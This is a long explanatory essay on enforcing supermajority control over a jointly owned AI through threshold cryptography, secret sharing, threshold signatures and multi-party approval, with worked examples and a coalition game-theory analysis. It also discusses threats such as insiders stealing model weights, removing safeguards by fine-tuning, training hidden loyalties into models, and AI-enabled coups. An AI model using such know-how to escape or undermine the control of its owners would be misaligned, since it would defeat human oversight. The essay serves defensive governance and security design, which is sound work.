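# Threshold Cryptography and Multi-Party Approval as Enforcement of Supermajority Control over a Shared AI

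## Why would the owners of a shared AI want their voting rule enforced by keys?

Threshold cryptography divides a secret key among several holders so that a fixed number of them must cooperate to use it. Multi-party approval, a looser and more familiar arrangement, blocks an action until two or more people agree to it. Companies use both to guard money and passwords. Some writers on AI governance now propose them for a harder job, enforcing a voting rule when several parties own one AI.

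The owners, who might be states paying for a joint project or firms in a joint venture, will probably sign a charter. The charter will probably require a supermajority, a set level of agreement above half, for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing the model or changing what it may refuse to do. But a charter restrains only those who choose to obey it or can be forced to. Enforcing the voting rule with keys would make a group without enough votes unable to act. Suppose nine owners each hold one share of a key, and any six shares are enough to use it (a "k of n" rule, where k is six and n is nine). A group of five owners could not use the key, however important they were.

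### What there is to take

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training, a computation that can occupy a data centre for months. Running the finished model, called inference, needs far less hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 or even 100,000 AI chips, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. The weights of the top openly published models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The owners may therefore spend a fortune on something that one person could carry out of the building. Whoever takes it would still need chips to run it, and because a few chips can run only a few copies, using the AI's labour on a national scale would require data centres.

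A partner who takes the weights also escapes the rules the owners wrote for the model's behaviour. Many safeguards sit in the weights, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and researchers have removed these safeguards by training a model further on relatively few examples, while keeping its full abilities. The other owners cannot easily undo a theft, because nobody can check whether a partner who promises to delete its copy has done so. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on many chips and in the checkpoints that engineers save, and because a developer can extract a copy from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider can.

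Encryption lets the owners control who reads the AI's weights. It uses a key, a random number too long to guess, to turn a file into apparent noise, and only someone with the right key can recover the file. Digital signatures let the owners control which orders a machine carries out. A signature is a number that a person computes from a message and a private key. Anyone can check it against the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly that message.

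### When the loser of a vote keeps the seal

A dispute at Arm China, a joint venture, closely parallels the problem. The British chip designer Arm owned 49 per cent of the venture, and a consortium of investors held the rest. On 4 June 2020 the venture's board decided to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu. Che reported at the time, in *Power struggle at China joint venture of chip designer Arm continues*, that Wu refused to leave or to hand over the company chop, the seal that authorises a Chinese company's official documents. With the seal, Wu stayed in effective control for nearly two years, by TechNode's (2022) account, and held up Arm's plans for a stock market listing. The dispute eased only in April 2022, when, according to Arm (2022), the board voted unanimously for new leadership and the Shenzhen authorities registered a new legal representative.

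The chop was in effect a one-of-one key, since the directors had the votes but Wu held the seal that made decisions take effect. A seal works only while officials and banks honour it, so Arm's shareholders could regain control through the registry. An AI's owners would have less recourse, because copied weights will run on any suitable chips without a registrar's consent.

Courts can act faster than they did for Arm and still fail to secure control of a company. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang Xuezheng, the chief executive of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia and founder of its Chinese parent, Wingtech. In February 2026 the court upheld the suspension and ordered an investigation into mismanagement (Reuters, *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia*, 2026). Meanwhile, according to a 2026 statement from Nexperia's headquarters, which is one side in the continuing dispute,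 managers of the company's Chinese entities ignored instructions, misappropriated corporate seals and opened unauthorised bank accounts. The Chinese business kept operating, and by September 2026 it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain and restarted a Dongguan plant that had handled about 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments before the split (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*). When the court imposed further measures in November, with penalties of up to 300 million euros, Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

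If the owners of a shared AI are in different countries, they should expect the same difficulty, and it will probably be worse because a sovereign state is harder to sue than a chipmaker.

### The majority and the insider

The owners of a shared AI can lose it in two different ways. A bare majority can fall short in a vote that requires two-thirds and go ahead anyway, taking the AI from the other owners. This majority may already employ the engineers and own the buildings, and it doesn't need to act in secret. Alternatively, an insider can take the AI from all the owners, including the majority.

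One such insider was Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, who copied more than two thousand pages of the company's AI trade secrets to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors indicted him in March 2024 and a jury convicted him in January 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The secrets concerned chips and data-centre software, with no mention of weights, but the case shows that a conviction can come more than three and a half years after the copying begins.

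The research group Forethought considers senior executives the most serious threat, ahead of engineers, because executives may already have the permissions they need or may simply demand them. Its paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) therefore calls for security that holds against even the most senior people in an AI project, who might otherwise gain access to a version of the model without safeguards or train a hidden loyalty into it.

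A company can easily protect itself against one of these threats and not the other. Suppose an AI company requires three of five signatures to release the weights, and all five signers work for the majority owner. A rogue engineer can no longer act alone, but the minority owners have gained nothing, because the majority owner can order all five to sign. Handing the keys to the minority owners fixes that, but it adds people and places from which something can leak. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one reader objected that a project of many countries might find it hard, if not impossible, to stop its technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the idea unworkable. Part of the reply was that the project could give its founders encrypted chunks of the weights instead of the weights themselves. Founders would then have a veto without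 a usable copy, which is the main attraction of dividing a key.

### Intelsat for AGI

That suggestion later became part of a full proposal, which the philosopher William MacAskill set out in January 2026 in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The proposal includes numbers, so it is a good one to test the cryptography against. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill modelled the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and letting the United States run the rest.

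The project would have nine founding members: the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Votes would be based on equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, those that agree not to train leading models on their own. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies that bought in would get no vote.

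Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can settle them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine). These decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what basic aims developers train into it.

Two physical measures would back the voting rule. The project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to each founder, so that only two-thirds of the founders together could unlock them. Although half of the computing capacity would be in the United States, the leaders of every founding member would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. MacAskill says both measures guard against "defection by the US", for instance if the US government took full control of the data centres once AGI exists. The feared majority is therefore also the host, the party with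 physical or legal control of the place where the AI runs.

He proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible". In the footnotes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he names Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method for dividing a key, as one way to do it, but doesn't discuss the engineering further. He thinks the United States plausibly would not accept the kill switches. In a milder variant, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its own if it believed the others were breaking the agreement. He says the plan's specifics are almost certainly off-base. He has also grown more hesitant about any international AGI project, partly because he now expects AI-driven progress in software to be less explosive than he once did, and partly because ordinary commercial incentives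 may be enough to make AI safe. Forethought does not currently plan to take this line of research further.

The plain-English draft treaty that MacAskill appended also has gaps. Its voting clause requires two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions but omits the separate requirement that two-thirds of founders agree. The treaty has no clause on split weights or kill switches, so a government that signed it as drafted would be promised a voting rule without these technical means of enforcing it.

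### What a threshold can be attached to

Forethought applies its unlocking threshold to the stored weights. This is the natural place to begin, because a thief can't use an encrypted file and the owners can keep the key in pieces until someone needs the model.

A locked model can't answer questions, however. Chips need the weights in a form they can compute with, so the running model needs separate protection. Once it is running, the owners might vote on who may use the AI, how many copies may run, or whether it should keep running.

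Training runs are a third point of control. Without control over them, a lock on the old weights would be much less valuable, because a party with enough chips and expertise could train a successor and ignore the locked model. The draft treaty addresses this by requiring the project's approval before a member trains any model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes votes during the development of a single model, in a project run by the US government alone. The project's board would have to agree by supermajority before training begins, before the later stage that refines the model and adds safety features, before staff use the model internally, and each time it gains access to new systems, data or computing resources.

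Finally, a threshold can cover changes to the code or to the behaviour rules, the document that describes how the model should act. An owner who can quietly rewrite these has less need to steal anything. Forethought recommends that several people review all code used in developing a model. It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and storing it in several safe places, which lets people detect later tampering but does not prevent it.

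### Promises, software and physical limits

A supermajority rule at any of these points can be only a promise. Hastings-Woodhouse's is a serious one, since she wants Congress to give the board legal authority over key decisions. Forethought ranks such rules by how well they last, with laws harder to establish than a company's internal policies but also harder to remove. Still, if a project director breaks the law by starting a training run that the board has refused, the run goes ahead, and the remedy may come too late. Arm's shareholders needed nearly two years to get theirs, and MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable while AI is advancing fastest.

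Software can enforce the rule in advance. For example, a server can withhold the weights until a second and third person approve the request. Forethought suggests multi-party permissions of this kind for models without safeguards. They stop most employees, but the server's administrator could bypass them or be ordered to. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power, but hopes that well-established ones will at least be difficult to remove.

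The strongest form of enforcement makes the forbidden act physically impossible, or close to it. Some designs achieve this through mathematics. If the threshold is six, a group with five shares cannot compute the key, even if the policy or the administrator changes. It would have to obtain a sixth share by persuasion, theft or force. Enforcement can also be built into hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt a model's weights during training and nobody can deploy the model outside an authorised environment without a key from an oversight body. That body could be a consortium, and its key could itself require k of n holders. Hardware enforcement depends on how well the chip resists an owner who has time to take it apart. Model locking's proponents also acknowledge that it does not prevent misuse inside the authorised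 environment once training is over.

Under Forethought's plan, cryptography would protect the divided weights and hardware would provide the kill switches, but only a promise would back the vote on how to use the AI. Once six founders have unlocked the weights for a purpose they all support, the divided key can't stop the host from using the AI for something else, so some other control has to.

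## How can a secret be divided so that only k of n people can use it?

Forethought's plan needs a key that any six of nine founders can use but no five can. Ordinary locks could do this, but clumsily. A textbook puzzle asks how eleven scientists can lock a cabinet so that it opens only when at least six are present. Every possible group of five needs a lock that none of them can open but everyone else can, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist needs 252 keys. Nine founders with a threshold of six would need 126 locks and 56 keys each. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir quoted the puzzle in *How to Share a Secret* and solved the problem with school algebra instead of locks.

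### Shamir's scheme

Two points determine a straight line, three determine a curve of the form a + bx + cx², and in general k points determine a curve whose highest power of x is k − 1. Shamir's method makes the secret the height of such a curve at x = 0 and gives each key-holder a different point elsewhere on it. Any k holders can then work out the curve and read off the secret.

Suppose the secret is 5 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x². All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17, so 19 becomes 2. Each holder receives one of the points (1,10), (2,2), (3,15), (4,15) and (5,2). The dealer then destroys the curve.

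When holders 1, 2 and 3 meet, they recover the secret by interpolation. Each multiplies their value by a number that depends only on who is present, and they add the results. Holder 1's multiplier is found by dividing each other holder's position by that position minus holder 1's, then multiplying the answers, which gives 2/(2−1) × 3/(3−1) = 3. The same method gives −3 for holder 2 and 1 for holder 3. The sum is 3·10 − 3·2 + 1·15 = 39, which is 5 modulo 17. A different trio uses different multipliers but recovers the same secret. For example, holders 1, 3 and 5 use 4, 3 and 11, which gives 107, and that is also 5 modulo 17.

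Now suppose only holders 1 and 2 turn up. They know that the secret is 3·10 − 3·2, or 24, plus holder 3's value, modulo 17. If holder 3 has 15, the secret is 5. If holder 3 has 10, the secret is 0 and the curve was 2x + 8x². If holder 3 has 5, the secret is 12 and the curve was 12 + x + 14x². Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one curve through the two known points. Because the dealer chose the other coefficients at random, all 17 curves are equally likely, so the two holders have learned nothing about the secret.

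Without the remainders, a single share could reveal something about the secret. In ordinary whole numbers, holder 2's share would be 19. The terms the dealer adds to the secret at x = 2 always add up to an even number, so holder 2 could tell from that share alone that the secret was odd. Real systems follow the same steps with a prime far larger than 17, because a typical key is 256 bits long.

George Blakley published a different scheme the same year, which is less efficient than Shamir's. Each holder gets a plane, and the secret is the point where enough planes meet.

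Shamir recommended thresholds just above half, because a key that requires five of nine shares survives the loss of any four and the theft of any four. Requiring six shares protects against five thefts but only three losses, so if four founders lose or destroy their shares, nobody can open the file again.

### Why divide a key and not the weights?

Each share in Shamir's scheme is as long as the secret, and no scheme with the same perfect secrecy can have shorter shares. If nine founders divided a terabyte of model weights this way, each would have to store a terabyte.

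*Secret Sharing Made Short* (Krawczyk, 1993) describes a method that needs less storage. It encrypts the file under a short random key, cuts the encrypted file into fragments with enough redundancy that any k of them can rebuild it, and uses Shamir's method only on the key. Each fragment is 1/k the size of the file. In Krawczyk's example, five servers hold a database with a threshold of three. His method needs 66 per cent more storage than a single copy, compared with 400 per cent more if Shamir's method is used on the database itself. For a one-terabyte model and a six-of-nine rule, each founder would store a fragment of about 170 gigabytes and a key share of a few dozen bytes.

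This is close to what MacAskill proposed when he suggested distributing parts of the encrypted weights. Splitting the weights adds little security, however, since the encrypted file is useless without the key. Each founder could instead keep a complete encrypted copy, which would better protect them against a host who deletes the original.

One drawback is that secrecy now depends on the cipher as well as on the sharing. Krawczyk didn't regard this as a practical limitation, which seems right for a good modern cipher. A more awkward drawback is that anyone who obtains the key can open every copy of that encrypted file from then on. The owners can encrypt the weights again under a new key, but they can't recall old copies.

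### Using a key without reassembling it

Shamir imagined a company that signs its cheques electronically. Any three executives insert their cards into a device, which rebuilds the company's signature key, signs the cheque and then destroys its copy. The device briefly holds the whole key, and whoever controls the device could keep it. With a shared AI, the device would probably be in the host's data centre.

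Cryptographers have since found ways to use a key while it stays in pieces. The table compares these methods with plain secret sharing and with multisignatures, in which every holder has a separate key.

| Arrangement | Does the whole key ever exist in one place? | Can an outsider tell who took part? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain secret sharing | Yes, whenever the holders use it | No; only whoever collects the shares can |
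| Threshold decryption | Not in use; at set-up only if a dealer creates it | Not from the decrypted message |
| Threshold signature | Not in use; at set-up only if a dealer creates it | Usually not, though some versions show it |
| Multisignature | There is no joint key to assemble | Yes, when the signatures stay separate |

Threshold decryption came first. In *Threshold cryptosystems* (1990), presented at a conference in 1989, Desmedt and Frankel objected to rebuilding a private key from its shares because the person who collects them may keep the key. They worked with ElGamal, a system in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the matching private key can decrypt it. Each ElGamal message comes with a one-time number c. To decrypt the message, the recipient computes c to the power of the private key.

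Holders 1, 2 and 3 can use the private key, 5 in the example, without revealing their shares. Holder 1 computes c³⁰ (the multiplier 3 times the share 10), holder 2 computes c⁻⁶, and holder 3 computes c¹⁵. Someone multiplies the three results and gets c³⁹. In a number system where powers repeat every 17 steps, c³⁹ equals c⁵, which is the value the recipient needs. At realistic sizes, working back from c¹⁵ to the exponent 15 means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer.

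For a shared AI, the encrypted message would be the short key to the weights file. Threshold decryption therefore protects the group's long-lived private key, but the file key still comes out whole on the machine that requested it. (Keeping the weights divided while a model runs is a much harder computation.)

Key-holders who answer decryption requests also have to watch for requests that disguise what is being decrypted. With plain ElGamal, an insider could alter the encrypted file key so that it matched nothing on record, ask the holders to decrypt this harmless-looking item, and then undo the alteration in the result to recover the file key. In *Securing Threshold Cryptosystems against Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, Shoup and Gennaro (2001) presented two practical systems and proved, in an idealised model, that they resist such attacks. They knew of no earlier practical threshold system with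 such a proof.

In 1991, Desmedt and Frankel showed in *Shared generation of authenticators and signatures* how k holders can jointly produce a signature in the widely used RSA system. Each holder sends a partial result to a combiner, who multiplies the results together. Nobody has to trust the combiner, because the combiner can't forge a signature even with the help of k − 1 holders.

Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a modern version, also known as RFC 9591. Signing takes two rounds:

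- Each signer invents two one-time secret numbers and sends out commitments, values that fix the numbers without revealing them.
- A coordinator circulates the message and everyone's commitments. Each signer returns a signature share, which combines the one-time numbers with the signer's key share, multiplied by the same kind of interpolation number as in Shamir's scheme.

The coordinator adds the signature shares. The interpolation happens inside the sum, so the result is an ordinary signature that existing software can check as if one signer had produced it. Each signature share depends on the message and the full list of commitments, which stops an attacker from mixing pieces of different signing sessions. Signers must delete their one-time numbers after use, because reuse can expose a key share.

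FROST stalls if a chosen signer sends a faulty share or stops responding. The coordinator can identify who sent a faulty share and restart with a different signer, but the protocol has no built-in way to identify a signer who refuses to respond.

The coordinator of a FROST signature knows who signed, but the public does not. Boneh and Komlo distinguish private threshold signatures like this one from accountable ones, which identify every signer and prevent any group from framing another. Hybrid schemes hide the signers from the public but let the holder of a secret tracing key identify them. Co-owners of an AI would probably want accountability, at least among themselves, since an owner who loses a vote will want to know which six approved.

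A multisignature is the simplest way to do this. Each founder signs with an independent key, and a machine acts only if it finds valid signatures from at least six of the nine keys on its list. This requires no dealer or joint setup, but the machine has to store the list and the rule, and somebody has to update both whenever membership changes. With a threshold signature, the machine stores one public key, which can stay the same when the holders change.

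Signatures and decryption also differ in what they enforce. Without enough shares, a thief who has the encrypted weights cannot read them on any machine. A signature requirement only restricts machines that check signatures. If the host can replace the checking program with one that accepts anything, the founders' signatures no longer matter, whether separate or joint. A signature can therefore authorise a training run or a new behaviour rule, but it can't keep a file secret by itself.

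Threshold cryptography lets k holders use the key without anyone rebuilding it. However, they can always rebuild it by pooling their shares and interpolating.

### Dealers and bad shares

A dealer who creates the key and hands out shares knows the whole key and could keep it. Desmedt and Frankel's 1989 paper suggests that the dealing centre can destroy itself afterwards, but this is hard for a government to verify.

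Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each founder picks a random number, splits it into nine shares by Shamir's method, keeps one share and sends one to each of the others. Each founder then adds up the nine shares they hold. Adding curves adds their heights at every point, including x = 0, so each total is a share of the sum of all nine numbers. That sum is the key, and nobody has ever computed it. In a careful protocol, the founders all commit to their numbers before seeing anything derived from the others' numbers, because the last to contribute could otherwise steer the result.

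This solves the problem for the key but not for the weights, because whoever runs the training cluster could keep an unencrypted copy.

Founders also need to know that their shares are genuine. A dishonest dealer could give some of them random numbers, and they would find out only when they tried to use their shares. A dishonest holder can do worse by submitting a false share. Suppose holder 3 in the earlier example submits 16 instead of 15. The group computes 3·10 − 3·2 + 16 = 40, which is 6 modulo 17, and finds that 6 doesn't open the file. Holder 3 knows that the answer is one too high and subtracts one to get the key, while the other two think that the procedure has failed.

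Verifiable secret sharing detects both kinds of cheating. In one common version, the dealer publishes g⁵, g³ and g², where g is a public number and the exponents are the coefficients of the secret curve. Holder 3, whose share is 15, checks that g¹⁵ equals g⁵ × (g³)³ × (g²)⁹. The right-hand side is g³², which equals g¹⁵ because powers of g repeat every 17 steps. A false share would fail this test, and the other holders can use the same test to check the share that holder 3 later submits.

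The published values weaken the secrecy slightly, because someone with unlimited computing power could work back from g⁵ to 5. Other versions keep the secrecy perfect but make the check depend on a hard computational problem, so a dealer could cheat only with an impossible amount of computing power.

### Changing the holders

Shares have to change over the life of a project, because a founder may leave, an official may lose a share, or a spy may have copied two shares and be looking for more. Shamir noted that a dealer can issue new shares of the same secret by choosing a new curve with the same value at x = 0. Old and new shares don't combine, so a thief has to collect k shares from the same set.

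Replacing shares in this way is called resharing, and it can also move a secret to different people with a different threshold. *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* (Desmedt and Jajodia, 1997) gives a method for doing this without ever rebuilding the secret. One of its motivating cases is the United Nations, since an organisation that decides by majority has to raise its threshold as it admits more members. MacAskill's project might need resharing for the same reason, because it would sell stakes to later members.

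Their method treats each old share as a small secret of its own. Suppose that holders 1, 2 and 3, with shares 10, 2 and 15, want to hand over to three new people under a two-of-three rule:

- Each old holder hides their share in a random straight line, say 10 + 4x, 2 + 7x and 15 + x, and sends each new holder one point on it.
- New holder 1 therefore receives 14, 9 and 16, and combines them with the familiar multipliers: 3·14 − 3·9 + 16 = 31, which is 14 modulo 17. New holders 2 and 3 get 6 and 15 in the same way.
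- The old holders erase their shares and the points they sent.

The new shares lie on the line 5 + 9x, which nobody chose or has seen. Any two new holders can recover the 5. For example, the first two can compute 2·14 − 6 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17.

Enough founders must actually erase their old shares, because those shares still work with one another. Desmedt and Jajodia show that this requires only a blocking group of the old holders, meaning a set large enough to prevent action by refusing. Under a six-of-nine rule, that is four founders. If only three erase their shares, the remaining six can still open the secret under the old rule, regardless of the new rule. No one can verify from outside that a founder has erased a share.

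Any six of the nine founders can reshare the key without the other three's agreement. RSA key shares grow longer with each resharing, a technical nuisance that ElGamal keys avoid.

### Weighted votes and two-part rules

Shamir weights votes by giving some people several shares. In his example, a company's president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, with a threshold of three. The president can sign a cheque alone, a vice-president needs one colleague, and it takes three executives to sign without anyone more senior.

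If each key share in MacAskill's project represented an eighth of a percentage point of equity, and the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent equally, the United States would hold 416 shares for its 52 per cent and each smaller founder would hold 15. A rule requiring two-thirds of all equity would need 534 of the 800 shares. Each share is only as long as the key, so even 416 would fit in a short email.

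His rule for major decisions also requires six of the nine founders to agree. To enforce both conditions, the founders can split the key, 5, into two numbers that add up to it modulo 17, such as 12 and 10. They divide the 12 into shares allotted by votes, so that recovering it takes two-thirds of the votes, and the 10 into one share per founder, so that recovering it takes six founders. A coalition that recovers only one number learns nothing about the key, because the other number could be anything. It must therefore meet both conditions to open the file.

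Designers can combine locks in this way to build any access structure (the full list of groups that may unlock a secret), as long as adding a member to an authorised group never makes it unauthorised. Complicated rules can require very many shares, but the kinds of rules a charter is likely to contain need few.

However, threshold schemes can't enforce some familiar voting rules. A founder can use a share only to consent, so the scheme treats an absent founder exactly like one who votes no. Many charters require two-thirds of those present and voting, and the scheme can't enforce that rule without someone everyone trusts to count the abstentions.

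Jo (2026), in *Sequence-Level Security for Active Weighted Signature Reconfiguration*, showed that a series of weight changes, each valid by itself, can give a coalition that started below the threshold full authority, so checking each sale of votes separately is not enough. Jo proposes a guard that counts all the signing material a coalition could hold, including stale shares from before a change, and rejects any update that would let the coalition reach the threshold. In Jo's tests, the guard rejected unsafe sequences and added only microseconds of work. A project that sells stakes over several years would need a similar guard, or a complete resharing after each sale, with enough of the old holders erasing their shares.

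### What the security rests on

Shamir's scheme is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, because k − 1 shares reveal nothing about the secret. In practice, it also requires that the dealer's numbers be truly random, that the holders' machines be secure, and that an attacker control fewer than k holders.

Threshold signatures and threshold decryption add the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Anyone who could quickly factor very large numbers could break RSA, and anyone who could quickly compute discrete logarithms could break ElGamal and FROST. A large quantum computer could do both. The danger is more urgent for decryption, because an attacker can copy an encrypted file today and decrypt it once such a computer exists, whereas signatures are at risk only from forgeries made after that point.

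Standards for threshold cryptography are still some way off. RFC 9591 is not a standard, although it has the consensus of the research group that published it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose cryptographic standards are used worldwide, held its first workshop on threshold cryptography in 2019. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited teams to submit complete designs with open-source code and performance tests. The outputs of a threshold scheme should be interchangeable with those of the ordinary version, so that a program that checks ordinary signatures also accepts a group's signature.

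The call set a provisional deadline of 19 October 2026 for complete submissions and gave about 2027 as the date for a first report. By late November, NIST had finished three rounds of previews, receiving 26, 10 and 24 written plans, but had not confirmed the deadlines for complete submissions. The report will compare the designs and may recommend further work, but it won't by itself create a standard.

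NIST also plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signatures and public-key encryption by 2035, and threshold versions used on their own would be disallowed too. As replacements, three of the teams propose dividing the signing key of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers, and others propose threshold decryption with similar resistance. Owners who want to encrypt weights before those designs mature could divide the key of an ordinary cipher by Shamir's method, which a quantum computer does not weaken, but some machine would then have to reassemble the key each time they use it.

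## How many approvals should be required, and from whom?

Under a k of n rule, any k owners can act and any n−k+1 can block, because their refusal leaves at most k−1 willing to sign. With nine owners, raising the threshold from six to eight cuts the number needed to block from four to two. Shamir saw the ability to choose the threshold as an attraction of his scheme. Requiring everyone's consent gives each member a veto that can paralyse the group, but a well-chosen k lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block it. He left open how large each should be, which depends on what the owners expect from one another, how often they lose keys, and what happens to the AI while they argue.

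### What a coalition can take

Suppose n owners are dividing a fixed surplus worth 1, and any k of them can seize all of it. A division is safe from a group of k only if that group already receives the full 1, since otherwise it would gain by seizing the surplus. If k is smaller than n, every owner is left out of some group of k. That group must receive everything, so the owner left out receives nothing. Every share is therefore zero, but the shares must add up to 1. So no division is safe from every group unless k equals n, when seizing the surplus requires all the owners.

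With nine owners and a threshold of six, for example, an equal split gives each owner 1/9 of the surplus. Six of them can seize it all and take 1/6 each. The three losers can then offer three of the winners 1/5 each and keep 2/15 each. All six in this new group do better than before, but another group can outbid them in turn. The first six could prevent this by resharing the key among themselves and erasing their old shares, which gives them a reason to move fast.

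Game theorists call the set of safe divisions the core. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) states the general result, already well known by then, that the core is empty unless some party has a veto, in which case every safe division gives the whole surplus to the veto holders. A charter that gives one owner the only veto is therefore stable in this model, but the other owners would hate the terms, because they compete for that owner's cooperation until they have nothing left to offer.

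A fixed surplus is a harsh assumption, however, because taking an AI from one's partners usually destroys some of its value. The losers may stop supplying chips, engineers may resign, and customers may leave. If seizure destroys a fraction d of the value, k of the n owners receive 1 − d by seizing the AI, compared with k/n under an equal split. They gain nothing by seizing it once d is at least 1 − k/n, so a higher threshold lets a smaller loss deter them. For nine owners, the required loss is 4/9 of the value at a threshold of five, 1/3 at six and 1/9 at eight.

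The excluded owners can sometimes inflict the loss themselves. Suppose that each of nine founders owns an equal number of the chips and can destroy its own, and that the AI's value is proportional to the chips available to run it. If six founders seize the weights, the other three can destroy a third of the chips, which is just enough to cancel what the six would gain. The same holds at any threshold, because the n−k excluded owners hold a fraction 1 − k/n of the chips. But because the loss only just cancels the gain, the six still come out ahead if the last third of the chips adds less than a third of the value, which seems likely when the most valuable work is done first.

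An outside party could also pay the owners to stay together, on condition that nobody defects. Bachrach and colleagues calculate that, with n owners and k required approvals, the smallest payment that works is n/k − 1 times the surplus. At six of nine, this is half the surplus. Each owner then receives 1/6 of the surplus in total, so any six already have as much as they could seize. The payment is 80 per cent of the surplus at five of nine and 12.5 per cent at eight of nine. A government might pay this for a joint venture of companies, but a project of nine governments has no obvious sponsor. Its founders would have to rely on gains that exist only while they cooperate, such as a share in the next model.

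### Lost keys and stolen keys

High thresholds make theft harder but accidental lockouts more likely. For a rough estimate of the theft risk, suppose that a spy can compromise each of nine key-holders with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance of compromising exactly five is 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, where 126 is the number of possible groups of five. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine gives a probability of about 0.0009 that the spy can meet a threshold of five. Suppose instead that each holder is unavailable with probability 0.1, because of illness, a broken device or a cancelled flight. At a threshold of six, four absences are enough to lock the owners out.

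| Threshold | Holders needed to block | Loss of value that deters seizure | Chance that a spy gets enough shares | Chance of a lock-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 4/9 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 1/3 | 0.00006 | 0.008 |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 2/9 | 0.000003 | 0.05 |
| 8 of 9 | 2 | 1/9 | 0.00000008 | 0.23 |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | None | 0.000000001 | 0.61 |

Requiring six approvals instead of five cuts the risk of theft about fourteenfold and raises the risk of a lock-out about ninefold, to roughly 1 in 120. That is probably a good trade for weights that nobody can recall once they leak. If eight were required, the owners would fail to open the file nearly one time in four. These figures assume that the holders fail independently, which colleagues and allies often don't.

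A lost share affects every later attempt to approve a decision, whereas a temporary absence only causes a delay. If one founder loses its share and nobody notices, the requirement changes from six of nine to six of eight, and the chance of a lock-out rises from 0.8 per cent to 3.8 per cent. The owners can prevent this with fairly little effort by checking regularly that every share still works and resharing the key when one doesn't.

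They can also reduce both risks by dividing each founder's share again. Suppose each founder spreads its share among three officials, any two of whom can use it. If each official fails with the same probability of 0.1, the founder fails with probability 0.028. At six of nine, the chance of a lock-out drops to about 0.00007 and that of theft to about 0.00000004. Even at eight of nine, the chance of a lock-out is only about 2.5 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, since three officials of one government may share a building, a supplier or a boss. Still, the founders could choose the threshold between them on political grounds and leave each founder to handle broken devices and illness among its own officials.

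The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society whose members study these methods, ran into trouble because its 2025 election had no such margin. Its members voted for three directors and four officers between 17 October and 16 November 2025, according to Daily Friend's *human fumble foxes crypto fiends* (2025). They used Helios, an online system that keeps ballots encrypted. The association's announcement, reposted to a mailing list in Gutmann's *When your security is too secure* (2025), describes the three members of the election committee as independent trustees, each holding part of the key material. All three had to take part in the count, so that no two trustees could secretly read votes or fix the outcome.

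One trustee, Moti Yung, then lost his private key, and the association had to void the election, Schneier reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Each Helios trustee generates their own key pair, heise online's *WTF* explains, so there was no dealer who might have kept a copy. Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association decided to require only two of the three keys in future, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

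If each trustee has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the new rule would cut the chance of a lock-out from 27 per cent to 2.8 per cent. But it also lets two trustees together read the votes, which the old rule was meant to prevent. After a lock-out, the association could ask its members to vote again, whereas the owners of an AI who lost the only key to its weights would have to repeat the training run, unless somebody had kept an unencrypted copy against the rules.

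### When the key and the vote disagree

Under Forethought's proposal, the United States can block any major decision with its 52 per cent of the votes, but any six of the nine founders can unlock the weights. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave out the United States.

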